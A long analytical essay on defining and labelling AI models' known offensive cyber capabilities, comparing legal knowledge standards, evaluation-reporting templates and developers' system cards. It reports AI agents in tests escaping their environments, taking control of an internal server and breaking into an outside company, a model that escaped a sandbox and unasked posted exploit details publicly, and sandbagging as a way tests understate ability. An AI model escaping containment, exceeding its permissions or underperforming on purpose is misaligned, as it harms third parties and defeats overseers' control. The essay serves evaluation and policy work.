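The break-in also shows how hard it can be to say when a company learned something. OpenAI's technical report gives the dates. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious network activity, which staff traced to an ExploitGym test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of an internal server. OpenAI made repairs, and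 the tests resumed on 7 July, four days before agents got into Hugging Face's production systems.

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the response in early July did not know about the message board or realize how significant the agents' communication was. If a company knows only what its leaders understand, OpenAI did not know until about 20 July, when it connected the activity on its own systems to the break-in. It knew some of the important facts almost two months earlier if anything an employee has seen counts as the company's knowledge.

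People outside the company sometimes discover a capability first. OpenAI has disclosed two other cases, both at outside evaluators, in which its models reached the public internet during cyber tests. A definition of "known" that covered only what the developer's own staff knew would miss what an evaluator had seen but not yet reported.

### What a claim of inability needs

De Gregorio wanted labels to include known limitations, which take more evidence to establish than capabilities do. One genuine success proves that a model can do something, but a failure may only mean that the testers used a bad prompt or stopped too soon.

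*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out what a developer would have to show to argue that a model, even without safeguards, lacks the ability to increase cyber risk significantly. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable, and industries such as nuclear power and aviation already use them.

The developer first describes a specific way the model could cause harm, including the attacker, the method and the target. In the paper's main example, someone with technical knowledge but no security expertise uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer focuses on the easiest harmful scenarios, because a model that cannot help with these is unlikely to help with harder ones.

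It then chooses tasks to stand in for the real attack, such as capture-the-flag challenges. It needs evidence from experiments or experts that a model failing these tasks would also fail to help in a real attack. To set the pass mark, it measures how well people at different skill levels do on the same tasks with only an internet search. The claim of inability holds if the non-expert with the model still does worse than a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next level up.

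Finally, the developer must show that it tried hard enough to draw out the capability. How hard it must try depends on the attacker. To rule out that the model could help a sophisticated group, testers would keep refining the prompts, tools and extra training until further work did little to improve the model's performance. Independent reviewers should then see the records, including transcripts of individual runs.

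Goemans and colleagues also list ways the argument could fail, which they call "defeaters". A developer under commercial pressure may choose tasks that its model does badly. A government may be able to train the model on a private collection of software flaws that the testers lack. The model may be sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. And parts of the template rest on assumptions with no evidence, such as that weak elicitation and sandbagging are the only important reasons a test might understate what a model can do.

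Leading developers' models now complete whole simulated intrusions, so these developers could hardly make the template's overall claim. They could still use its steps to argue for narrower claims, such as that a model cannot disrupt industrial equipment.

The number of attempts matters even more for a failure than for a success. If a model fails all ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker would have about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. It takes about 100 attempts, all failures, to bring the upper limit down to 3%, and that limit applies only to the scaffold and budget the testers used.

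A short label has no room for a full safety case, but it can give the number of failed attempts and avoid the word "cannot". A task nobody tried is a test gap and should never appear as a limitation of the model.

### How the law treats knowledge

The narrowest standard that lawmakers and courts have used for other products is actual knowledge, which means that someone was aware of the fact. It is fair to a company that made an honest mistake, but it also protects a company whose employees don't share what they know. American courts have sometimes dealt with this by adding together what different employees know. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court upheld a bank's conviction for failing to report large cash transactions, and approved a jury instruction that the bank's knowledge was the sum of its employees' knowledge. By that reasoning, what one OpenAI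 team saw in May and what another found in July would both count as known to the company, even though no leader had connected them.

A broader standard also covers what a company should have known. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a case about asbestos insulation, another federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and said they had a duty to test their products. This standard would help with a developer that avoids testing to stay ignorant. But testers can always try more elicitation, so after almost any attack, a lawyer could point to one more scaffold, or a token budget ten times larger, that would have revealed the capability. A court or regulator could reduce this hindsight problem by asking only whether the developer had used the methods that were publicly known at the time. Goemans and colleagues similarly suggest that testers follow public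 leaderboards to keep up with the best elicitation techniques.

Section 8(e) of the US Toxic Substances Control Act sets a useful standard between belief and proof. A company that makes, processes or distributes a chemical must tell the Environmental Protection Agency when it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk. The duty depends on the information the company holds, so it applies even if managers remain unconvinced or the evidence falls short of proof. Under the agency's guidance, a company has obtained the information once an officer or employee capable of appreciating its significance has it, and then normally has 30 days to report.

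If the same rule had applied to OpenAI, the deadline would have depended on whether a regulator thought that the team that saw agents reaching the internet in late May should have recognised the danger. If so, a report would have been due around 25 June, more than two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. If the reporting period began only with the alert on 27 June, the report would have been due on 27 July, two weeks after the break-in ended.

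The rules for US drug labels address another part of the problem, deciding what caused an effect. A manufacturer must add a warning about a serious hazard as soon as there is "reasonable evidence of a causal association" with the drug. It doesn't need definite proof, but it needs more than the fact that some patients fell ill after taking the drug. In a test of an AI system, the equivalent question is whether the model or the scaffold produced the result. Riegler and colleagues answered it by changing one part of the system and keeping the rest the same, much as in a drug trial. Requiring some causal evidence also keeps trivial warnings from obscuring serious ones.

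### A working definition

The chemical rule is probably the best starting point for capability labels, because it requires neither certainty nor the attention of senior managers. Adapted to AI, it might read:

A developer knows of an offensive capability once it has good evidence that an identified version of the model, in a described setup, has carried out an offensive task at least once. It is enough that one person who works for the developer or tests on its behalf has this evidence and can judge the result's significance. The task does not have to be part of the test. A developer knows of a limitation only if that version of the model failed a described task in a stated number of attempts, with at least as much elicitation as the developer used for the successes it reports.

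Two further rules would make this practical. A developer would have 30 days to check an apparent success. If it still had no answer by then, it would have to list the success as unconfirmed. The developer could leave a confirmed capability off the label only if it had tested older public models or ordinary tools on the same task, under the same conditions, and found that they did just as well.

DeepSeek-R1's quiz score would not count, because answering questions about attacks is not an offensive task. The score would be a good reason to run practical tests.

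The small model in the pipeline built by Riegler and colleagues is a harder case. The pipeline carried out an offensive task, so the capability is known, but only for the whole system. The model's developer could probably leave it off the model's label, since ordinary software performed nearly all of the task. But the developer could not list the model's zero out of nine as a limitation, because that result came from a weaker scaffold than the one that succeeded. Riegler and colleagues want whoever assembles a system to share the duty to assess it, because they would know far more about its abilities than the model's developer.

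Anthropic could have left Amazon's finding off Fable 5's label, because other public models had matched it in Anthropic's tests. But the label would still have had to list what the underlying model could do without safeguards, including the abilities that made Mythos 5 unusual. The definition would not have settled the government's main worry, because a way around a safeguard is not a new capability. A label would need a separate statement about how well the safeguards hold.

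Under this definition, OpenAI would have known by 27 June at the latest, and arguably by late May, that its agents could escape their test environment. The definition does not set a deadline for disclosure. The model that did most of the damage was never due for release, so a label required only at release would never have appeared. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale, and its label would have needed an update.

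Mythos Preview's failure on Cooling Tower, the simulated attack on industrial equipment, could count as a limitation if the label gave the number of attempts, the token budget and where the model got stuck. A later version of the model completed Cooling Tower. The original entry would still have been accurate for the version that failed, but relying on it for the newer version would have been dangerous.

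## What a label would say and how developers' labels could be compared

A label that read "this model can take over a company network" could be true and still mislead almost every reader, because it leaves out which version of the model the testers used, how many attempts it needed, and whether anyone was defending the network. Another developer might leave out different facts, making the two labels impossible to compare. No one seems to have written a standard form for reporting offensive capabilities yet. The best starting point comes from chemistry and biology, where researchers have worked out what a developer should report about a test for dangerous abilities.

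### Three templates to borrow from

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) list 28 things a developer should report when it tests whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. They revised the list with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, non-profits and AI companies.

| Group of criteria | What the developer reports | Use in a cyber label |
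|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3) | The attacker and harm in question, the scores that would show the ability is present or absent, and a sample task | Carries over, though a sample task must not reveal an unpatched flaw |
| Test construction, grading and scoring (9) | The number and type of tasks, who wrote the answer key, who or what graded the answers, and how far graders agreed | Mostly unnecessary where a program can check success |
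| Model elicitation (3) | The exact version, the safeguards active, and the prompts, tools, scaffold and resource limits | Carries over in full |
| Model performance (3) | Typical and best scores, uncertainty and number of runs, and results under other conditions | Carries over in full |
| Baseline performance (5) | How people did on the same test and under what conditions, or why there is no such comparison | Carries over, with public tools and older models added |
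| Results interpretation (5) | The conclusions, what would have changed them, a forecast, the time staff had to consider the results, and any disagreements | Too long for a label, except the forecast |

McCaslin and colleagues expect that extending STREAM to cyber would be fairly easy, and they are probably right about elicitation and performance. The grading criteria need the most cutting. STREAM has nine because experts often have to judge written answers about laboratory work, and experts disagree. A program can usually check whether a model reached its goal on a cyber range, so one line on scoring is enough. The longer list is useful when a model searches for unknown flaws, because people have to confirm each flaw.

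A cyber label would also need to state who was defending the target and how much access the model had at the start. The STREAM standard has no separate criterion for either, because a virology question involves no opponent.

STREAM gives credit only for information in the model report itself, so readers don't have to search a separate benchmark paper. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government institute, which vouches for it in the report. Both rules could also apply to labels.

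STREAM measures how well a developer reports a test, not how good the test was. A developer could give its model one attempt, no tools and a tiny budget, and still get full marks for describing this accurately. Readers could at least see how weak the test was. Reed (2025) has already used STREAM as a checklist to compare the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

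STREAM's template runs to three pages, which is long for a label. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a card of about one page, with tables for capability tests, safety tests and risk assessments by outsiders. It includes cards for three models, filled in as far as public documents allowed. The section for outside assessments is empty on all three, and the section for safety tests is empty for Qwen3-4B-Base and Gemini Flash 2.0. OLMo 2's card gives a single safety score of 80.6, an average over six sets of tests that doesn't show how the model did on each one.

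Those empty boxes are the best argument for a fixed form, because readers notice an empty box much sooner than a missing paragraph in a long report. But the EvalCard records little about test conditions. It includes prompting style but has no fields for token budgets, number of attempts, scaffolds or cyber tests. Dhar and colleagues also want each card to link to a procedure for challenging its claims, which would suit a capability label.

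Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) took a different approach in *Evaluation Cards*, despite the similar name. They argue that developers have rarely kept up with forms they must fill in by hand, so they built software that collects published results, matches different names for the same model or test, and flags missing information. It covers 5,816 models and about 102,000 results. For 96.5% of the results, the publisher had left out at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half of cases.

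An EvalCard is easier to read, while Reuel and colleagues' system lets a reader trace a score to the exact part of the test and scoring rule behind it. But the system can only collect published information. Developers could combine the two approaches by publishing each capability label as a one-page card for people and the same fields as data for software to collect.

### The fields and the mistakes they prevent

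In spring 2026 people argued over whether Claude Mythos Preview was better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) traces part of the disagreement to people confusing two versions of Mythos Preview. Some results came from an early version, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. Others came from the much stronger version that Anthropic gave to partner organisations on 7 April. A label that identifies the exact model version stops readers from applying one version's result to another with the same name. Under STREAM, developers should also say whether they tested the version they released and, if not, how much the two differ.

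The label should state which safeguards were on. Otherwise, readers may mistake a refusal for an inability, or assume that any customer can get the help that testers got from an unprotected model. Ideally, the label should report results both with and without safeguards, since removing them does not always raise the score. McCaslin and colleagues mention an OpenAI report in which the version with safeguards did better on two chemical and biological tests, possibly because the retraining that removed the other version's refusals also made it less capable.

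A description of the task should cover the target, its defences and the model's starting position, so that nobody mistakes success in an empty simulation for success against a real company. It should also separate finding flaws from exploiting them, because a single "cyber" score would hide the difference. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in writing exploits, but could not tell how much better the model was at finding flaws, because Anthropic's partners had also started spending far more on looking for them.

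The label should list the scaffold and tools. Otherwise, as Riegler and colleagues' pipeline showed, readers may credit the model with work that ordinary software did.

A label would give the number of attempts and the computing budget so that readers don't mistake a difference in testing for a difference in capability. For its cyber ranges, OpenAI reports whether the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. Anthropic allows eight attempts on a test of financial software, and many other published scores are based on one. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Its score would be 10% with one attempt, 57% with eight and 81% with sixteen. Three developers could accurately publish those three figures for equally capable models.

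A baseline stops readers from treating an old ability as new. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a heavily audited piece of networking software, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The maintainers had reportedly run several other AI scanners on the code before, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws than those scanners. A label that reported the curl flaw without this baseline would be accurate but would sound far more alarming than it should.

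A label should note where its human baselines came from. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute timed experts on just over a third of the tasks in its main set and relied on estimates for the rest. McCaslin and colleagues warn against comparing new models only with other models, because each one may look only slightly more dangerous than the last while the absolute level of danger keeps rising.

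A label needs separate fields for limitations and test gaps, because if it omits both, readers can't tell what the model failed to do from what was never tested. A fixed list of tasks would make the gaps obvious. The Frontier Model Forum has suggested abilities that could form this list: planning an attack, finding and exploiting an unknown flaw, writing complex malware, gaining wider access inside a system, and attacking a well-defended target without human help. A label could have a row for each ability, and developers would have to write "not tested" beside any they had not tested.

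The label should name any outside evaluator and list the tests that evaluator ran, so that readers do not assume the evaluator confirmed every result when it checked only one.

The date and expiry help readers avoid relying on an old result. In November 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber task the best models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and two models soon exceeded the new trend. These figures describe successive models, but older models also improve as people build better scaffolds for them. STREAM asks developers to forecast improvements over the next three to six months, and over 12 to 24 months for open-weight models. Six months would be a sensible default expiry for a label, although the failures it lists may go out of date sooner.

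### A label for Claude Mythos Preview

The AI Security Institute published enough about its first test of Mythos Preview to fill in most of a label. The institute was writing a blog post, not a label, so the gaps below are not a criticism of its test.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Summary | Took over a small, undefended, simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Model version | Claude Mythos Preview, early version from before release; no version number given |
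| Safeguards | Not stated |
| Task | "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack ending in control of the whole network. The model starts with access to the network. No defenders or defensive software, and no penalty for setting off alerts |
| Scaffold and tools | Network access; other details not stated |
| Attempts and budget | 10 attempts of up to 100 million tokens each |
| Success rate | 30% (95% interval: about 7% to 65%); average of 22 steps completed |
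| Baseline | Human expert: 20 hours (estimate). Claude Opus 4.6: average of 16 steps, no full takeover |
| Limitation | Did not complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial equipment, within 100 million tokens. Got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part. Number of attempts not stated |
| Test gaps | Networks with active defenders; gaining first entry from outside |
| Outside evaluator | AI Security Institute, which also built the test |
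| Date and expiry | Tested before release in April 2026; expires after six months or when a newer version comes out |

The interval contains every true success rate that could plausibly produce three successes in ten independent attempts. With a true rate of about 7%, the model would succeed three or more times in only 2.5% of ten-attempt tests, and with a rate of about 65%, it would succeed three times or fewer just as rarely. A hundred attempts with 30 successes would narrow the interval to about 21% to 40%, but could use ten times as many tokens.

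The 26% upper limit for a model that fails all ten attempts is the success rate, *p*, at which ten failures in a row have a 5% chance:

(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.26

An entry of "0 of 10" needs that limit beside it, or many readers will take it to mean "cannot".

Combined with the success rate, the average number of steps shows how far the failed attempts got. Mythos Preview's ten attempts averaged 22 steps, or 220 in total, and the three complete takeovers account for 96 of those. The seven failed attempts therefore averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Claude Opus 4.6's average of 16. Mythos Preview's advantage came largely from its three complete takeovers.

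The limitation would not yet meet the working definition, which requires a stated number of attempts. Epoch AI lists every model except the later Mythos Preview at 0 of 10 on Cooling Tower, and this probably includes the early version. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, so the failure is not evidence that the task was longer than The Last Ones.

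The expiry date also has a problem, because the label would have been out of date on the day of release. According to Epoch AI, the institute's first results came from the early version, while partner organisations received the stronger one. The stronger version later took over The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. This was twice the early version's success rate, but ten attempts are too few to show that its ability had doubled, since the confidence interval runs from about 26% to 88%. If the two versions were equally capable, a gap at least this wide would still occur 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The stronger version's success on Cooling Tower and its results on other tests make a real improvement more likely.

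### What blocks comparison

Two developers could both fill in this form honestly and still produce labels that can't be compared, because they chose different tests. The Frontier Model Forum listed nine public benchmarks that its members had cited in their reports, and only two appeared in the reports of more than one company. Amazon, Anthropic and Meta had all used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all used SWE-bench Verified, which tests ordinary programming. The list is incomplete, but it includes no hacking test that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all used.

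Token budgets differ too. The AI Security Institute limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task in its main set so that it can compare results over time. It acknowledges that its results understate what the models can do because of this limit and its simple scaffold. With more tokens, the models succeed so often that the institute can no longer calculate the length of task they can handle. A label should therefore give one result at a low, standard budget for comparing models, and another at the highest budget the testers could manage, for judging the danger.

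Developers also disagree about how much ability should cause concern. The Frontier Model Forum collected the capability thresholds its members were using in January 2026. The last column of the table below shows how each threshold applies to the result on The Last Ones.

| Developer | Threshold for extra safeguards or review | Does 3 of 10 on The Last Ones reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice | Not by the first route, because the network was undefended; this test says little about the second |
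| OpenAI, "Critical" | Without human help, builds working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or carries out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a general goal | No |
| Anthropic | Significantly enhances or automates sophisticated, destructive attacks | Unclear; depends on "significantly" and "sophisticated" |
| Google DeepMind, "Uplift level 1" | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | No range test can settle this alone |
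| Meta, "Cyber 1" | Automates the takeover of a company-sized network that follows best security practice | No, because the network was undefended |
| Meta, "Cyber 2" | Finds and reliably exploits critical unknown flaws in popular, well-secured software before defenders can patch them | Not tested |
| Meta, "Cyber 3" | Causes widespread economic damage through large-scale fraud and scams | Not tested |

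The four companies measure different kinds of things. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly describe what a model can do. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on expected harm, which would change if the world's defences improved, even if the model stayed the same. Meta includes fraud, which a network test cannot measure.

The Frontier Model Forum accepts that words such as "significant" leave room for developers' judgement, and that its members have not agreed on what counts as state-of-the-art security. An outsider therefore learns very little when a developer says a model is "below our threshold". A label should put the test result first and the developer's classification after it.

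### A shared set of tests

The most direct way to make labels comparable is for every developer to run the same tests. This already happens with CyScenarioBench, a private test by the security firm Irregular in which a model must carry out an attack from start to finish. Irregular confirmed to Epoch AI that scores from different companies are comparable, so readers can compare models more easily than they could from system cards that use different tests. Claude Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of runs, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 16.6%, while Meta's Muse Spark and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro completed none.

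Shared tests become less useful over time, however. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks in the AI Security Institute's main set every time, even with the 2.5-million-token limit, so those tasks could not distinguish it from a better model. Tasks also leak into training data, and a high score may then reflect memory. To guard against leaks, Gray Swan keeps the test questions for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* private, and its own staff run them on each new release. The tracker's most prominent tests measure safeguards and cheating by AI agents, but the same arrangement would work for offensive capabilities.

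Private tests are harder for outsiders to check, and even good tests contain errors. Epoch AI estimates that about 5% of the tasks in CyberGym, a set of 1,507 known flaws, have descriptions too vague for a model to identify the right flaw. ExploitGym's creators estimated that only 60 to 70% of its tasks were possible under the usual settings. Yet OpenAI's models had solved 700 of the 898 tasks, or 78%, by July 2026, so either the estimate was too low or OpenAI ran or scored the tasks differently. A reader who assumed that a score of 100% was possible would have underestimated the models.

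Testers can deal with saturation by adding harder tests before models reach the top scores on the old ones, and combining the results. Epoch AI merged about fifteen benchmarks into one index, which put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the previous trend and GPT-5.5 three months ahead. The 90% interval for Mythos Preview was three to 13 months, so the index can show a big jump but not its exact size. Most of the benchmarks test how well models write exploits, so the index is a much weaker measure of how well they find flaws.

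Despite these faults, a shared set of tests is the only remedy that produces results readers can compare directly. It would work best if an outside body owned the tests, set the budgets and retired each test once leading models scored near the maximum.

### Common tiers

A government could sort models into agreed levels of danger. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would have the standards agency NIST, the national laboratories and several security and health agencies define hazard levels for AI within six months. The levels would cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and each would have required safeguards. The proposal bases them on the categories the United States uses for nuclear facilities and for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes.

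Tiers are attractive because a hospital manager could understand "level 3" without knowing what a token is. But unlike the danger from a given quantity of plutonium, the danger from an AI model's hacking skills can change within two years, because it depends on how well potential victims have defended themselves and what attackers can already do. Officials would have to keep moving the boundaries between tiers, or nearly every new model would be in the top one.

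Tiers also need to be based on a shared set of tests. The Frontier Model Forum found it still unclear which combination of evidence shows that a model has crossed a threshold. If each developer could choose its own evidence, two models in the same tier might have little in common. A tier would also hide any difference between a model that barely reached it and one that almost reached the next. A label should therefore give the test results as well as the tier.

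### A severity scale

Anthropic's draft severity scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, rates ways of getting around a model's safeguards ("jailbreaks"). It has five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each step up to be several times more serious than the last. Raters consider four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
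- How many different targets or types of attack does it work for?
- How much effort and skill does it take to turn the jailbreak into a working attack?
- How easily could an attacker obtain the technique?

If the answer to the opening question is "no further", the rating is 0 and scoring stops. Otherwise, the raters add the four scores to set a provisional level. They may raise this level, for instance if the model has revealed a critical, previously unknown flaw in widely used software, but not lower it. Without the power to raise it, low scores for breadth and ease could outweigh one extremely dangerous result.

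Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a very serious flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell just before then would have scored high for capability gain. The same jailbreak would score 0 today, because every scanner detects the flaw. The rating therefore needs a date, as a label does. The rating also shares a weakness that McCaslin and colleagues saw in comparisons between models. As public tools become more dangerous, each new jailbreak adds less to them and scores lower, even if attackers can do more damage than ever.

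The scale rates jailbreaks, so it cannot rank models, but a label could still borrow some of its questions. The questions about what attackers gain and how widely it applies would work for any offensive capability. The questions about effort and access concern the safeguards, so they would fit in the separate statement a label needs about how well those safeguards hold.

### Who is writing standards

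Work on rating jailbreaks has moved fastest, probably because of the dispute over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) calls the government's export order to Anthropic unprecedented, and the government and Anthropic had no agreed scale for how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic has proposed a scale with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, according to Quartz (2026). In November the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own system, as Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. The Forum's system resembles CVSS, the scoring system that security teams already use to rank software flaws. Both Anthropic's scale and the Forum's system are still proposals.

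Government institutes have concentrated on how to run tests. The AI Security Institute agreed in May 2026 to work with its Australian counterpart on best practice in AI evaluation, and in June it began releasing parts of its evaluation software. If developers adopted the same software, differences in scaffolds and scoring would affect their results less. The agreement does not require any developer to test or report in a particular way.

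None of these projects has yet produced a common form for reporting offensive capabilities. A cyber version of STREAM would probably be the quickest to finish, because McCaslin and colleagues have already published a template and invited others to build on it. Its writers would have to add fields for defences and starting access, cut most of the grading criteria, and persuade developers to agree on at least one shared test. Getting that agreement will be much the hardest part, because a developer whose model looks alarming on the shared test could no longer choose a test that makes it look safer.

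## What developers publish now

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all report on their models' offensive capabilities, usually in a system card, but each chooses its own tests and format. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), for example, assesses cybersecurity, weapons and harmful manipulation under the company's own risk framework. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) treats cybersecurity as one of four areas in which future models could cause severe harm.

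Developers have not always published on time. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a system card. On 9 April, Fortune (2025) reported that critics said this broke the company's promises to the US government and at an international summit. Some recent safety documents have appeared more promptly. OpenAI published its *Safety overview* (2026) on 3 September, the day it released GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November, and Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the models' system card two days later in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

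The table below gives the main offensive capability results for five models. Astra's scores come from Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, and those for Gemini 3 Pro and Muse Spark come from Epoch AI, which took them from the developers' reports.

| Model | Developer's document | Offensive results |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | System card, 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced the model | 100% on Cybench; 83% on CyberGym, against 67% for Claude Opus 4.6 |
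| Claude Mythos 5.1 | System card, September 2026 | At least as good as Mythos 5 across Anthropic's internal tests; well ahead of Claude Opus 5 on almost all of them |
| GPT-6 Astra | Safety overview, 3 September 2026, release day | OpenAI's first model to reach its "Critical" cyber threshold; 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Frontier Safety Framework report, November 2025 | Completed no runs of CyScenarioBench |
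| Muse Spark | Meta's safety report, published by June 2026 | Completed no runs of CyScenarioBench |

Astra alone scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, while OpenAI's models had solved 78% of the same tasks by July. The 78% counts every task that any of the company's models had ever solved. Both figures can be accurate, but readers who saw only one would get a very different idea of what OpenAI's models can do depending on which one it was.

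The zero for Gemini 3 Pro is a poor guide to Google's later models. According to ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*, Google disclosed in the card for the next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, that it had reached the company's alert threshold for cyber capabilities.

### The system card for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview is probably the most detailed of these. The system card is about 245 pages long, and Anthropic published it even though only selected partner organisations would get access to the model. Employees had been using an early version of the model since 24 February, six weeks before the card appeared.

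Seven of the pages cover cyber capabilities, starting with three in-house tests. The first was Cybench, the set of 40 hacking challenges. Anthropic left out five because of limits in its testing infrastructure, and Mythos Preview solved each of the other 35 in all ten attempts. Anthropic concluded that Cybench was now too easy to reveal much about leading models. It also found that it had been marking some successful answers as wrong, so some of its published scores for older models may have been too low.

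CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce known software flaws from a short description. Mythos Preview scored 83%, 16 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6, but that gap may be overstated. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's later card for Claude Opus 4.7 listed a higher score for Opus 4.6, 74%, though whatever raised that score might also have raised Mythos Preview's.

In the last test, the model had to turn crashes in the Firefox 147 browser into working exploits. Anthropic sorted the crashes into 50 categories and gave the model five attempts at each, 250 in all. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the technical post that accompanied the card, reports 181 working exploits and 29 cases of partial control. If the working exploits came from the same 250 attempts, the success rate was 72%. Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in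 several hundred attempts at the same task.

Almost all of the 181 exploits relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those two and repeated the test, Mythos Preview still outperformed the older models, and it used four flaws across both versions of the test. The test also left out Firefox's sandbox, the barrier that stops a malicious web page from reaching the rest of the computer, so a success was not a complete attack on a Firefox user. The test did not measure how well Mythos Preview finds flaws, because Opus 4.6 had already found the crashes.

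Except where noted in the card, Anthropic tested the final version of Mythos Preview with its safeguards, and the cyber section doesn't mention a helpful-only model. Refusals can't have lowered a score of 100%, but they could explain some of the CyberGym tasks the model failed. Anthropic ran all three tests with extended reasoning off and effort at its default level, although the model could use a separate tool to think between steps. An attacker with access to the model could choose stronger settings.

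Outside testers then tried an early version on simulated networks. It took over a company network, a task that would take an expert more than ten hours and that no other leading model had completed. It failed on a network simulating industrial equipment, and it found no new way out of a properly configured and fully patched sandbox. Anthropic described these results as a lower bound because performance was still improving when the model reached its token limit.

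In this part of the card, Anthropic reports both successes and failures and warns that the networks lacked defensive tools. But it does not name the testers or the simulated networks, or give a token limit or number of attempts. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the company network was the AI Security Institute's The Last Ones range or a different test.

One of the most striking offensive findings appears outside the cyber section. In a test of the model's conduct, a simulated user told an earlier version to escape from a secured computer, which was supposed to reach only a few online services, and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model built a multi-step exploit that gave it broad internet access, then emailed the researcher. Without being asked, it also posted details of the exploit on several obscure but public websites.

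Anthropic reported the escape in the alignment section, as an example of reckless behaviour. It stressed that the model had not reached its own weights or any internal systems. The escape would still count as a known offensive capability of that version under the working definition proposed earlier, but a security team that read only the cyber section would have missed it.

### What the technical post added and withheld

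Carlini and colleagues made much broader claims than the card's three tests could support. They reported that Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user asked it to, and that it had found thousands of high- or critical-severity flaws.

The post is strongest where it gives the number of attempts and a comparison with older models. In one test, Anthropic ran each model once on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash it caused from tier 1 (a basic crash) to tier 5 (full control of the program). Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each reached tier 3 once and went no higher. Mythos Preview reached tier 5 on ten fully patched programs.

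Another test used flaws that developers had already patched. The researchers gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and it picked out 40 that looked exploitable. It then wrote working exploits for more than half of those. Because the flaws were public, the model's training data might have included information about them. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, since the model wrote equally sophisticated exploits for flaws that nobody had reported.

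They also described how they searched for unknown flaws. They put a program and its source code in an isolated container, gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a security flaw, and left it to experiment. To avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times, they had each copy of the model focus on a different file. Another copy then checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

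About a thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and turned up a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash a machine remotely. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues pointed out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. A label that gave only the $50 figure would make the attack look hundreds of times cheaper than it was.

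The post also usefully reports what Mythos Preview failed to do. The model found flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had failed to exploit any of them because other defences blocked it. It also failed to write a working exploit for a flaw in the software that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart.

Other claims are harder to assess. Engineers with no formal security training reportedly asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit by morning. This is an important claim about what a novice could do, but the post omits how many engineers tried and how often they failed. The section on browsers also omits the number of attempts, but it includes the detail that the model built the first stage of those attacks alone and researchers then worked with it to make them more severe.

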